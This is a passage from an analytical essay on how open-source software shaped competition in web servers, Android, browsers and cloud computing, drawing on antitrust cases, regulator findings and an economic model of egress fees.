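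Terbush, Korthof and Behlendorf (1996) replied publicly that the standard required older software to accept that label. AOL had helped write the standard, and about eight million people used its software every day. Several Apache developers quietly adjusted their own servers because their clients needed those readers, but they did not change the official version. On 23 December another developer, Hartill (1996), told a standards mailing list that AOL had agreed to remove the block.

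Behlendorf's explanation is that Apache ran 40% of web servers, so AOL would have had to tell its subscribers that they couldn't reach a fifth or more of the web. That fraction looks too high, since the test version had been out for only days. But AOL's engineers could see that the rest of Apache's users would upgrade eventually, and Apache's share gave its developers a strong position. Standards bodies, by contrast, can't make a company follow the rules they publish. A competitor also couldn't buy Apache and shut it down, as it could a commercial server that followed the standard.

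Behlendorf's other example, JavaScript, is weaker because it supports the case for open protocols at least as well as the case for open code. JavaScript, the language for small programs inside web pages, behaved so differently from browser to browser in the 1990s that developers had to detect the visitor's browser and adjust their code. Browsers had no equivalent of Apache, which fits his argument. But they also had no agreed standard for much of what JavaScript did, and by his own account, the first serious attempt at one came when the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, stepped in.

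Apache's decline also suggests that the protocol mattered a great deal. In 2002 a Russian programmer, Igor Sysoev, began writing nginx, an open-source server that could handle many more simultaneous connections in less memory. Both programs followed HTTP, so a site could switch between them without its visitors noticing. The *July 2019 Web Server Survey* (2019) reported that Apache had kept more than a third of all sites from June 1996 until February 2016. nginx overtook it by number of sites in April 2019. O'Reilly now argues that a market stays open when people can easily replace one component with another, whatever their licences. Netscape's customers could leave its closed server for the same reason.

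So HTTP probably deserves most of the credit for letting website owners change servers. But in the late 1990s Netscape and Microsoft both had a reason to alter HTTP in their own favor, and Apache's market share made that risky. Even after Microsoft won nearly the whole browser market, any feature that needed its web server, IIS, would have failed on most websites.

### Cloudflare and the sites in front

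The next table gives shares of the million busiest sites. The figures come from Netcraft's *July 2014 Web Server Survey* (2014), the 2017 survey, and Netcraft's *March 2023 Web Server Survey* (2023) and *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026). The March 2023 survey also gives the 2009 figures.

| Date | Apache | nginx | Microsoft | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 67.6% | 3.2% | 18.9% | no separate count |
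| July 2014 | 51.4% | 19.7% | 12.4% | no separate count |
| July 2017 | 39.3% | 29.0% | 9.9% | no separate count |
| March 2023 | 21.2% | 21.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| July 2026 | 15.6% | 20.0% | under 3.9% | 28.3% |

Cloudflare's share means something different from Apache's. Cloudflare is a company that runs a network of data centres between visitors and websites, keeping copies of pages close to readers and absorbing floods of hostile traffic. Its basic service is free, according to Netcraft's *January 2023 Web Server Survey* (2023), the first to put Cloudflare at the top of the busiest sites. Netcraft can see only the program that answers its request, so it counts a site that runs Apache behind Cloudflare as Cloudflare's. Some of Apache's apparent decline therefore comes from sites that still run Apache but have put Cloudflare in front of it.

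The 2009 shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,900, far above the regulators' threshold of 1,800, while the 2026 shares give only about 1,500. Yet Apache's share in 2009 gave nobody any power over price, because its foundation gave the program away and anyone could copy it. Cloudflare has a smaller share, but it is a single firm that can change its terms.

Cloudflare used nginx for years, then replaced it with its own program, Pingora, which it announced in 2022. In 2024 it published much of Pingora as open source. A competitor can now copy that code, but it would still need data centres in hundreds of cities to offer the same protection. A small site can leave Cloudflare fairly easily by pointing its address elsewhere, so this concentration involves little lock-in unless the site also uses Cloudflare for storage and databases.

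Search and social media became much more concentrated. O'Reilly credits open source with letting Google and Amazon grow outside Microsoft's control, and Facebook began in 2004 as PHP pages and a MySQL database. Cheap, open software helped all three companies start but did little to stop them from becoming dominant. In 2024 the federal court that had ruled against Microsoft found that Google, with about 90% of American searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly.

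A rival search engine can run the same free server and fetch the same public pages as Google, but it lacks Google's record of what billions of people searched for and clicked on. HTTP doesn't require Google to share that record. It doesn't require Facebook to share its record of who is friends with whom either, so a Facebook user who moves to another network has to persuade her friends to move too.

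## Android and Chromium: open code led by one company

Google's two largest open-source projects are Android, which runs most of the world's phones, and Chromium, which supplies the code inside most web browsers. Anyone may copy either of them, but Google's employees do nearly all the work on both, and Google keeps some of the programs and services around them closed. By contrast, nobody owns Linux or Apache, and no single company employs most of the people who write them.

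### The open base and the closed apps

In 2005 Google bought the company that had started Android. Google earned most of its money from ads beside search results, and people were about to start searching on phones. *Antitrust* (European Commission, 2018), which announced the Commission's decision against Google, describes Android as part of a strategy to keep people using Google's search engine on phones. Otherwise a phone maker, or Microsoft with its own phone system, could have chosen a different search engine for them. In Spolsky's terms, phones are a complement of search, and a free operating system made phones cheaper.

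The open part of Android is the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), which combines the Linux kernel with the basic functions of a phone, such as making calls and starting apps. Google publishes most of it under a permissive licence, and Samsung changes it heavily for its own phones. The closed part includes the Play Store, Search, Maps, Gmail, YouTube and Google Play services, a program that runs in the background.

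Play services matters because other companies' apps depend on it. A taxi app, for example, usually calls functions in Play services to show a map and to alert the passenger when the car arrives. A set of such functions is called an application programming interface, or API. On a phone that has only AOSP, the map may be blank and the alert may never come. The developer could rewrite the app to use another supplier's functions, but that is hardly worth doing for a few thousand customers. Google did not dispute that the gap between its closed APIs and the open code had widened throughout the years European regulators examined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026).

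### What phone makers signed

Until 2018, a device maker that wanted Google's apps had to accept several contracts. The first was an anti-fragmentation agreement, in which the maker promised that every device it sold with Android or a fork of Android would pass Google's compatibility tests, even if the device had no Google apps. The European Commission accepted that Google could set standards for phones carrying its own apps and objected only to the agreement's coverage of devices without them.

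The maker could then sign a distribution agreement, which licensed Google's apps as a bundle. To get the Play Store, it had to pre-install Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. Makers told the Commission that they couldn't do without the store, because buyers expected it and could not lawfully download it themselves. Outside China, the Play Store accounted for more than 90% of the apps people downloaded on Android devices.

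Google also offered some large makers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue if they installed no rival search engine on an agreed range of devices.

These terms made small experiments expensive. Imagine a maker with 50 models that wants to try a fork on one tablet. The tablet would breach the anti-fragmentation agreement, so the maker could lose the Play Store on the other 49. A rival search engine faced a similar obstacle. If Google paid a maker $5 for each of ten million phones, a rival that wanted a place on one million of them would have to make up the whole $50 million, or $50 a phone. (The figures are invented, but the argument is the Commission's.)

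### Acer, Amazon and Huawei

In September 2012 the Taiwanese computer maker Acer cancelled a Shanghai launch event for a phone running Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Google had threatened to withdraw Acer's Android licence for its other phones, according to *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure (Updated)* on Alizila. Alizila is Alibaba's own news site, but Google's public statement fits the account. Google called Aliyun an incompatible version of Android and pointed out that Acer had promised not to ship one. Alibaba replied that Aliyun was a separate system that happened to run some Android apps. Acer had little choice, since about 90% of its phones ran Android.

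The day after the cancelled launch, Google (2012) defended its compatibility rules, describing Android as "freely available to anyone wishing to use it." Alibaba could do as it liked with the code, but that didn't help it much, because the companies that could have put Aliyun on phones had signed contracts with Google.

Amazon also approached other manufacturers about Fire OS, the Android fork on its own tablets. Six of the largest refused, telling Amazon that a deal would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Amazon's Fire Phone, launched in 2014, lost $170 million before the company scrapped it, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is preparing a new Android-based tablet, marking break from Fire OS*. Google argued that Fire OS had failed for several reasons, including the lack of the Play Store. The judges accepted that there might be other causes but noted that these were also connected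 to Google's policies.

Fire OS survives on Amazon's tablets and on televisions, but it has trouble keeping up with Android. Amazon's device list for developers includes televisions and streaming sticks from 2025 and 2026 that still use Android 11, which Google released in 2020. One 2025 stick runs Vega, a newer Amazon system that isn't Android. Amazon was also planning a tablet for about $400 that would run Android instead of Fire OS, according to Android Authority's *Amazon could shake up the tablet market with a higher-end model* (2025).

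In May 2019 the United States restricted American companies from dealing with Huawei, then the world's second-largest phone maker, and Google stopped licensing its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could keep using AOSP, since nobody could take back published code, and it built its own app store and substitutes for Google's APIs. Its sales held up in China but fell sharply in Europe. From 2020 American limits on its chip supply hurt its sales everywhere, so the earlier fall in Europe is better evidence of how losing Google's apps affected sales. Using AOSP gave Huawei about five years to write a replacement, and in October 2024 the company released a version of HarmonyOS that contains no Android code.

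Android does well in China without Google. Google closed its search engine there in 2010 and doesn't offer the Play Store, so Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo build phones on AOSP with their own app stores. Hundreds of millions of people use these phones, and lacking the Play Store is no disadvantage because no phone there has it. The same companies install Google's apps on the phones they sell abroad. This suggests that the open code is good enough to compete with, and that forks fail elsewhere mainly because they lack what Google leaves out of it.

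### The European case

In its 2018 decision, the Commission explained how control of Android protected Google's search business. Outside China, Google had more than 95% of the market for phone operating systems that manufacturers can license, and it had more than 90% of the search market in most European countries. By putting Search on nearly every Android phone and keeping forks off the market, Google denied other search engines the places where they might have become the default.

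The Commission compared Android with Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's search engine, Bing, pre-installed. In 2016 Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices but fewer than 25% on Windows phones. People who bought a Windows phone may have already liked Microsoft's products, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of pre-installation, but only a very strong preference would explain the whole gap.

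The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. It rejected the part about revenue sharing because the Commission had made errors in working out whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Google's payments, and had denied Google a proper hearing on the point. Google appealed again, and the EU's highest court dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

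Google had argued that without the anti-fragmentation terms, other companies would profit unfairly from its work. The General Court answered that Google had accepted that risk when it chose to publish the code. Google could have protected its reputation by reserving the name "Android" for approved versions.

Neither court required the Commission to work out what would have happened without the contracts. The case therefore establishes that the contracts could keep phones running Android forks out of shops, and that Amazon lost some manufacturers because of the contracts, but not that people would have bought the phones.

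After the 2022 judgment Google told reporters that Android had created "more choice for everyone, not less," according to BusinessLIVE's *European court fines Google over €4bn for using Android system* (2022). This is fair for phones, since Google counted more than 1,300 brands selling Android devices in 2018. A small company could make a smartphone without writing or buying an operating system, and millions of people who couldn't afford an iPhone bought an Android phone. Google also had reason to worry about fragmentation, because incompatible versions of Unix had made programs expensive to move between systems in the 1990s. But its contracts went further than compatibility required. They limited competition among operating systems and search engines, though manufacturers still competed on hardware and price.

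### What replaced the old contracts

Google rewrote its European contracts after the 2018 decision. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2025) describes the new contracts in *Appendix C* to a decision on mobile platforms.

| Agreement | What the maker does | What the maker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility commitment | Meets Google's technical standard | The Android name and logo |
| Distribution agreement | Pays a fee per device and puts the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and YouTube on the home screen | Google's apps, except Search and Chrome |
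| Search and Chrome licences | No fee, no required position | The two apps |
| Placement agreement | Puts Search, or Search and Chrome, in prominent positions | A payment per device |
| Revenue sharing | Meets further conditions, such as making Chrome the default browser | A share of Google's revenue |

A maker can now take the Play Store without Search and Chrome, but it would have to pay the fee and forgo Google's payments. The regulator studied five makers that accounted for about 75% of Android smartphones in the UK in 2024. Each recovered at least its full fee through placement payments and also received substantial revenue sharing. Google therefore effectively pays makers to use its free operating system. A rival system's developer would have to match those payments, which the regulator considers a barrier to entry.

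Device makers can also accept payments for promoting Gemini, Google's AI assistant, as Samsung has. In July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision requiring Google to give competing AI services effective access to 11 Android features.

### Private development and registered developers

An open-source licence covers code that its owner has published, but doesn't oblige the owner to publish on any schedule or to let outsiders watch the work. Google used to develop some parts of Android in public, such as its Bluetooth software, and most of the rest in an internal copy that only companies licensing Google's apps could see. In March 2025 it confirmed that it was moving all Android development to the internal copy, according to Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private* (2025). Its engineers had been losing time to conflicts between the two copies.

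Since the start of 2026, Google has published new Android source code twice a year instead of four times, though it still releases security fixes monthly, as Android Authority reported in *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). The code for a September 2025 update came out two months late, according to heise online's *Android*.

Android Authority expected private development to matter little to most people who build their own versions of Android, because they start from finished releases anyway. That seems right for hobbyists, but a company competing with Samsung is in a worse position, because Samsung can see the next version while Google is writing it.

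Google's newest rule applies to app developers, including those who never use its store. Google (2025) announced that Android would require developers to register their identities before people could install their apps on certified devices, meaning those that ship with Google's services. It had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in apps on the Play Store, and it said criminals were hiding behind anonymity. According to a count by F-Droid, an open-source app catalogue, certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (cited in The Hacker News, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, 2026).

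The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from participating stores, including those run by Samsung and Xiaomi (Keverenge 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google will start extending it to all countries in January 2027 and, over several months, to apps from every source (Pogorelec 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source, with a side door*).

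Keep Android Open, a campaign against Google's developer registration rule, objects that developers will have to pay Google a fee, send it government identification and accept its terms before sharing an app even with friends. Google has since said students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without a fee or identification. Users can also turn off the registration check, but they must restart the phone and wait 24 hours, according to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026). The wait would hinder a scammer who is coaching a victim over the phone, but it would also put off many customers of a small app store whose developers refuse to register.

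Google's malware figure is a good reason to check apps from the internet, but a weaker reason for Google to do the checking, particularly for apps in Samsung's store. A fork of Android could leave the check out, but phones running it couldn't come with the Play Store.

### How Firefox broke Internet Explorer's hold

By 2003 people did about 95% of their web browsing with Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Microsoft had beaten Netscape and saw little reason to spend more on browsers, so it released no major new version between 2001 and 2006. But Netscape had published its browser's source code in 1998, while it was losing, and the Mozilla project spent years rewriting it into Firefox, whose first full version came out in November 2004. Firefox could keep several pages open in tabs, which Internet Explorer couldn't, and it had a better reputation for security. Users could switch in a few minutes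 because Firefox opened the same websites. Its share peaked at about 32% in late 2009, according to StatCounter.

Mozilla, a non-profit with little money, used Netscape's code to bring competition back to the browser market after Netscape had closed. Firefox also gave website owners a reason to test their pages in more than one browser, which helped the next competitor.

Google introduced Chrome in September 2008. Its rendering engine, the code that displays web pages, came from WebKit, which Apple had forked from a volunteer project for Linux desktops. Chrome ran complicated pages quickly, and Google advertised it on its own search page. By StatCounter's figures, Chrome overtook Firefox in November 2011 and Internet Explorer in May 2012. According to the Commission, Google began tying Chrome to the Play Store in August 2012, so those contracts can't explain how Chrome won on personal computers,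 though they probably helped it on phones.

In January 2025, StatCounter put Chrome at about 67% of web use worldwide, Apple's Safari at 18%, Microsoft's Edge at 5% and Firefox at under 3%.

### Why Microsoft gave up its own engine

Chromium is the open code from which Google makes Chrome, a closed product. Microsoft launched Edge in 2015 with its own engine, but web developers tested mainly in Chrome, and pages that worked there sometimes broke in Edge. In December 2018, Microsoft announced that it would switch Edge to Chromium. The problem was harder to escape because Google owned popular websites as well as the leading browser. In July 2018, a Mozilla manager complained that YouTube loaded about five times more slowly in Firefox and Edge than in Chrome because its new design used an outdated interface that only Chrome supported. Behlendorf had feared something similar from Netscape and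 Microsoft in the 1990s.

When Microsoft built the new Edge, it removed or replaced more than 50 of Google's services, and it had its own search engine and user accounts to use instead. Smaller companies had fewer substitutes. In March 2021 Google cut other Chromium browsers off from the service that syncs bookmarks and passwords between devices, and some of their users lost syncing, which the open code alone couldn't provide.

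Google made about 94% of the changes to Chromium in 2024, by its own count. That gives the project a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of contributor concentration of more than 8,800, compared with about 350 for the Linux kernel. Microsoft could afford to maintain a fork, but it would face the compatibility problem again as soon as the fork behaved differently from Chrome.

### What rivals could refuse in Manifest V3

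Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, and many of the most popular ones block advertisements. Under Google's old rules for extensions, Manifest V2, the browser showed the blocker each request a page made, and the blocker decided whether to allow it. Manifest V3, which Google proposed in 2018, requires the blocker to supply a list of rules in advance, which the browser then applies. Google argued that an extension that sees every request can spy on its user and slow down pages. Critics answered that a fixed list adapts less well to new kinds of advertising, and that Google earns most of its money from advertising. By mid-2025 Google had switched off Manifest V2 extensions in Chrome.

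The practical loss may be small, since researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt found in 2025 that ad blockers rewritten for Manifest V3 stopped ads and trackers about as well as the old versions. But uBlock Origin, a blocker with tens of millions of users, could continue in Chrome only as a reduced version.

Other Chromium browsers could refuse Manifest V3, but keeping a feature that Google removes takes more work than turning off one it adds. In 2021 Google tested FLoC, which sorted people into advertising groups by their browsing history. Brave and Vivaldi, two small Chromium browsers, left it turned off, and Google dropped it the next year. To refuse Manifest V3, they would have had to maintain code that Google was deleting and adapt it to each new version of Chromium. They would also have needed somewhere to offer the old extensions, because Google's store was removing them. Brave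 promised to support four of them and hosts those itself. Both browsers also have built-in ad blockers, which Google's extension rules don't affect.

Firefox, which has its own engine, kept the old method. Chrome's share of web use didn't fall in 2025, and Firefox had no visible gain from the people who had complained.

### Who pays for Firefox

Firefox depends on the money Google pays to be its default search engine. In May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, told an American court that Firefox earned about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google. By those figures, Google provided roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue. Mozilla tried Yahoo as a partner in 2014 but went back to Google three years later.

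Muhlheim was testifying after Google had lost the case over its search monopoly. The government wanted the judge, Amit Mehta, to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for default positions. In September 2025 he refused to order the sale. He banned exclusive deals but allowed the payments to continue, partly because ending them could badly hurt the companies that received them. Mozilla had argued for keeping the payments.

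## How the public cloud was built on open source and became concentrated

Google kept its hold on phones by publishing an operating system but withholding the apps that buyers expected. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), instead took open-source programs that other people had written, ran them in its own data centres and rented customers the use of them, so customers never received a copy of the parts Amazon wrote itself.

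Customers of a public cloud share a provider's computers and pay for what they use. Infrastructure services supply processing, storage and network connections, and the customer installs and maintains the software that runs on them. Platform services supply software to build on, such as a database. Many of these are managed services, which the provider runs for the customer. An online shop could rent a machine and install MySQL on it, or it could rent a managed database and leave the provider to run the machine.

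### What Amazon began renting in 2006

AWS opened its storage service, S3, in March 2006 at 15 cents a gigabyte per month. In August it began renting virtual machines by the hour through a service called EC2, at 10 cents for the smallest. A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a complete one. Amazon divided up its computers with a program called a hypervisor. It used Xen, which researchers at the University of Cambridge had published as open source in 2003.

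Xen ran quickly because the operating system inside each virtual machine called the hypervisor directly, so Xen did not have to imitate real hardware in full. This required changes to the operating system's kernel. Anyone could make them to Linux, but only Microsoft could supply a modified Windows. New processors were beginning to make the changes unnecessary, but EC2 offered only Linux at first. It added Windows machines in October 2008, at 12.5 cents an hour.

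Linux also suited hourly rental because a customer could start 200 machines after lunch and switch them off by evening without buying a licence for each machine or processor, as most commercial software then required.

Amazon wrote the software around Xen that takes a customer's request, finds a physical machine with room, starts the virtual machine, connects it to storage and the network, and bills for it. Customers use this software through a public API, but its code is closed. In 2017 Amazon began replacing Xen with its own hypervisor, based on a component of the Linux kernel. It also moved much of the work onto circuit boards it had designed, so the open code now sits between Amazon's control software and Amazon's hardware.

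### Why the licences did not reach Amazon's own layer

Linux and Xen both use the GPL, which requires a company to share its changes only if it redistributes the software. Amazon never had to publish its control software, because the hypervisor stays in Amazon's data centres and so is not redistributed. (A customer who starts a Linux machine arguably does receive a copy of Linux, and Amazon publishes the source of its own version.) Even if Amazon had shipped Xen to every customer, it would not normally have had to publish a separate program that sends Xen commands, because copyleft covers only a program and works derived from it.

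Some programmers saw the first gap well before EC2 existed. Affero, a small company, published the Affero GPL in 2002 with help from Stallman's Free Software Foundation. The foundation considered putting a similar rule into version 3 of the ordinary GPL, but in 2007 it issued a separate licence instead, so the stricter terms applied only to projects that chose them. Linux and Xen stayed on version 2 of the GPL.

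The Affero GPL would have changed less than its supporters hoped. A company that runs the program unmodified has no extra obligations to users, and the licence still does not cover a separate control layer. Google forbids its employees to use Affero code, which protects Google but also deprives those projects of a large potential contributor. Several database companies later wrote stricter licences aimed at cloud providers.

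Stallman thought that no licence on server code could solve the problem. In 2008 he told the *Guardian* that relying on cloud computing was "worse than stupidity". In a 2010 essay, *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, he argued that people who run a closed program at least have a copy of it, while people who use a program on another company's server do not, and the company can change the program or read their data at any moment. Publishing the server's source code frees the company that runs the server but not the people who use it. Stallman made an exception for renting a machine, real or virtual, if the customer chooses what runs on it. That exception would cover infrastructure services but not most platform services.

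His objection was about users' control over their own computing, so it would apply equally to a tiny host with a hundred competitors. O'Reilly, who was thinking about business, pointed out in his 2004 essay *The Open Source Paradigm Shift* that Google and Amazon's shop ran on Linux, although nobody could download either of them. He thought publishing the code wouldn't have achieved much, since Google's code is of little use without its data and the people who keep it running. Like Christensen, he expected software to become a cheap commodity. He thought control would pass to companies that ran services and gathered data from their users.

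That forecast was good for search and social media and about half right for the cloud. Control moved to the companies that ran the services, but AWS's customers own their data, and AWS doesn't improve its services by studying that data, as Google does with searches. AWS benefits from the data mainly because it is expensive to move.

### Two firms with most of the infrastructure market

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent nearly two years examining this market. It collected revenue and customer data from the providers, read their internal documents, held hearings and commissioned interviews with customers. It was legally required to decide whether any feature of the market harmed competition, and its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (July 2025) concluded that several did.

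The table gives its estimates for the UK and the European Economic Area, which it published as ranges to protect confidential figures. The last column gives worldwide shares for the final quarter of 2025, which *Dynamic Competition in the Cloud* (Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues, 2026) takes from Statista.

| Provider | Infrastructure, UK and EEA, 2024 | Platform, UK and EEA, 2024 | Worldwide, late 2025 |
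|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% | 28% |
| Microsoft Azure | 30–40% | 20–30% | 21% |
| Google Cloud | 5–10% | 5–10% | 14% |

The worldwide shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index a little above 1,400, which American regulators would not call highly concentrated. But those shares combine infrastructure with platform services and include China, where Alibaba leads. For infrastructure in the UK and EEA, the index is at least 1,825 with all three firms at the bottom of their ranges, and about 3,300 with all three at the top. Since 2020 Microsoft has gained share in infrastructure and AWS has lost some, so the leaders compete with each other.

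Platform services look less concentrated because many independent software companies sell them. Most of those companies rent their machines from a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud providers (AWS, Microsoft or Google). The CMA therefore thought these companies put little pressure on the infrastructure providers. For instance, a company that sells a hosted open-source database may compete with AWS's database while renting its machines from AWS.

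AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return investors require. In a market that is easy to enter, new firms would compete such profits away. A new cloud provider can copy Linux for free on its first day, as AWS did, but it must also build data centres and networks. These are the largest cost of entry, and the provider can't recover the money if the business fails. Its average costs will also be higher than those of the large providers, and many customers want a range of services that it doesn't have yet.

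Whether customers overpay is harder to establish. The CMA found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen, and customers praised the quality of the services. To illustrate the stakes, it calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, British customers, who spent £10.5 billion in 2024, paid about £500 million too much. The 5% is hypothetical, not an estimate of the actual overcharge.

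The CMA thought AI had not changed this picture much by mid-2025, because the customers renting specialised chips were mostly a small number of AI developers. It expected AI to matter more over time, and judged all three hyperscalers to be strong in that business and the other cloud providers much weaker.

### Why under 1% of customers switch each year

The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. Multi-cloud, the use of two or more providers at once, is more common among large customers, but even they usually spend most of their money with one.

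Part of the explanation is that each provider's services work differently. Suppose a shop rents a bare Linux machine from AWS and runs MySQL on it. Moving to Google means copying the files to another Linux machine, which is tedious but fairly predictable. If the shop instead stores its orders in DynamoDB, a database that AWS designed and sells only as a service, Google can't offer the same database, so programmers must rewrite all the shop's code that reads or writes orders. They must also rebuild the access rules for employees and programs, because each cloud handles permissions differently. Tools such as OpenStack and Kubernetes were attempts to make clouds interchangeable, but they do not replace a proprietary database.

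So an open licence makes leaving a cloud easier only for customers who run the software themselves, and people pay for managed services largely to avoid doing that.

The CMA's *Appendix N* reports a range of customer estimates for how long a move takes. A large supermarket said its simplest programs would need more than a month and its most complex over a year. A financial institution estimated that its move would take twelve months and occupy about 1,000 employees. A start-up's move could take only weeks.

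Then there is the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a provider's data centres. (Moving data in is usually free.) AWS's list price for sending data to the internet from its main American and European regions starts at 9 cents a gigabyte and falls with volume. A customer that takes out 100 terabytes in one month pays roughly this:

| Data | Price per gigabyte | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 terabytes, less a free 100 gigabytes | 9 cents | $913 |
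| Next 40 terabytes | 8.5 cents | $3,482 |
| Last 50 terabytes | 7 cents | $3,584 |
| Total | | $7,979 |

Storing the same data in S3 costs about $2,300 a month, so moving it out costs about as much as storing it for three and a half months. Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, would charge about $780 for the same transfer. That fits a 2023 finding by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, cited by Biglaiser and colleagues, that the three hyperscalers charged five to ten times as much as smaller rivals.

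A company spending millions on the cloud could easily pay $8,000 once. The fee is a bigger burden for a customer that wants to use two clouds permanently. If the shop keeps its records at AWS and copies 100 terabytes to Google every month for analysis, it pays nearly $96,000 a year at list prices, on top of whatever Google charges.

All three hyperscalers dropped the fee for departing customers in early 2024, ahead of European rules that would require it. When the CMA reviewed the programmes in spring 2025, customers had to apply in advance and finish within 60 days unless they got an extension. Microsoft refunded the fee only after the customer had left completely and applied a second time. AWS and Google based the credit on the amount of data stored, so it covered moving everything once. A company that runs its old and new systems side by side during the move may need to send some data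 several times. None of the programmes covered permanent use of two clouds.

### Committed spending and Microsoft's licences

Many large customers promise a provider a certain amount of business, say $10 million over three years, in return for a discount. The CMA also found that these deals do not harm competition in their present form, because rivals could match them and still make a profit. It took a similar view of the free credits that providers give new customers, but warned that larger credits might become a problem.

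It did find harm in the way Microsoft licenses older products, including Windows Server and the database SQL Server, which many companies can't or won't give up. AWS and Google have to buy these products from Microsoft in order to offer them, and Microsoft charges them more for some products than it charges its own Azure customers. If an Azure customer pays $100 for SQL Server and AWS pays $120, AWS must charge $20 less for the rest of the bill to match Azure. Microsoft also refuses to license some products to AWS and Google at all.

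An open-source program such as Linux has no owner who can raise the price a rival such as AWS pays for it, so every cloud host has the same licence cost for that software. This benefit of openness reaches even customers who have never thought about licences. Microsoft rejected the CMA's conclusions and said the cloud market had never been so competitive.

### What the providers say about low switching

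AWS and Microsoft both told the CMA that their free-switching programmes tested the theory that egress fees trap customers. Few of AWS's more than half a million customers had asked to use its programme. AWS concluded from this that customers were satisfied, and found it hard to believe that a sophisticated company could be harmed by the fee and not notice its removal. Microsoft argued that if the fee were a serious barrier, far more customers would have taken the offer.

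The providers also say that using several clouds is complicated regardless of price. Data takes time to travel between data centres, and staff must learn more than one set of tools. Google told the CMA about a large customer that needed two to three years to set up such an arrangement for one older Microsoft system.

The CMA called the uptake figures inconclusive. Customers may not have heard of the programmes, may have doubted they would qualify, or may have been waiting for a contract to end. Egress fees might also be a real barrier but not the largest one, so that removing them alone would lead few customers to switch. AWS offered two case studies to show that 60 days was enough time to move. One customer had moved from its own computers rather than from another cloud, and the other had moved only live video streams.

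The low uptake is decent evidence that egress fees are not the main reason customers stay, but it is much weaker evidence about lock-in as a whole. A switching rate of 1% could mean that customers are happy or that leaving would take them a year and 1,000 staff. The customers' own estimates of the work involved are better evidence, although some probably come from customers who like their provider and have little reason to look for an easier way to move.

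### A model of egress fees

Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues study what providers gain from egress fees and what happens when a regulator limits those fees. In their model, two providers are at opposite ends of a line and customers are spread evenly along it. The further a customer is from a provider, the worse that provider suits her. Every customer's needs change between the model's two periods, which moves her to a new random point on the line.

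Each provider sets its first price and its egress fee at the start, and its second price after customers have chosen. Let *c* be the cost of serving a customer, *t* the loss a customer suffers from using a provider at the far end of the line, *k* the old provider's cost of transferring the data, and *s* the customer's own effort in moving. Without regulation, each provider sets the fee

*f* = (2*t* + *k* − 2*s*)/3,

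and the second-period price is

*c* + *t* + (*f* − *k*)/2.

A provider that collects $50 from each departing customer loses less when a price rise drives some of them away. The fee therefore raises the later price for everyone, including customers who never leave. In the first period, providers cut their prices to win customers, as printer makers do.

In an invented example, *c* is $10, *t* is $90, *k* is $10, *s* is $20, and a dollar in the second period is worth 90 cents today.

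| | No regulation | Fee capped at transfer cost | Fee banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress fee | $50 | $10 | $0 |
| First-period price | $88 | $88 | $93 |
| Second-period price | $120 | $100 | $95 |
| Customers who switch | 11% | 33% | 39% |
| Average customer's gain from regulation | | $26.00 | $28.75 |
| Gain after subtracting providers' losses | | $4.00 | $3.75 |

Capping the fee at the provider's cost of the transfer is best for society overall. The customer then faces the full $30 cost of a move, $10 for the data and $20 for her own effort, and moves only if the new provider is worth more than that to her. Under a ban on fees, she doesn't pay the $10, so some customers move even when the benefit is less than the full cost. In this example, customers still do best under a ban, and society does better than with no regulation. But if the transfer cost the provider more than $28, a ban would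 leave society worse off than no regulation.

In the model, providers can profit from making moving harder when the fee for it is capped, because the extra effort keeps customers from leaving and weakens price competition. Without regulation they have no reason to do this, because a customer's wasted effort earns them nothing and they would rather collect a fee. In the example, any cap has this effect once a move costs customers more than about $44 in effort. A provider could then steer customers towards databases and tools that exist nowhere else. Biglaiser and colleagues conclude that a limit on fees should come with rules that make services work together.

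They also find that egress fees stop mattering if providers can fix both periods' prices in advance, because a higher second price has the same effect as the fee. They disclose a grant from Microsoft to their research centre. The warning about bans would please Microsoft, but the finding that every cap reduces providers' profits would not. A bigger worry is that customers in the model use only one provider at a time and get entirely new needs in the second period. Under the best policy, a third of customers in the model switch, against fewer than 1% a year in the real market, so the model is a better guide to the direction of price changes than to their size.

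### Regulation up to December 2026

The CMA's investigators recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a designation under a new British law that lets the CMA impose binding rules on a company. In March 2026 the board chose voluntary steps for cloud services instead. The CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026) lists what the companies offered:

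- British customers get 180 days of free transfers when they leave, and leaving a single service is enough to qualify.
- Transfers between two clouds in regular use cost no more than the provider's own cost.
- AWS and Microsoft will link their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

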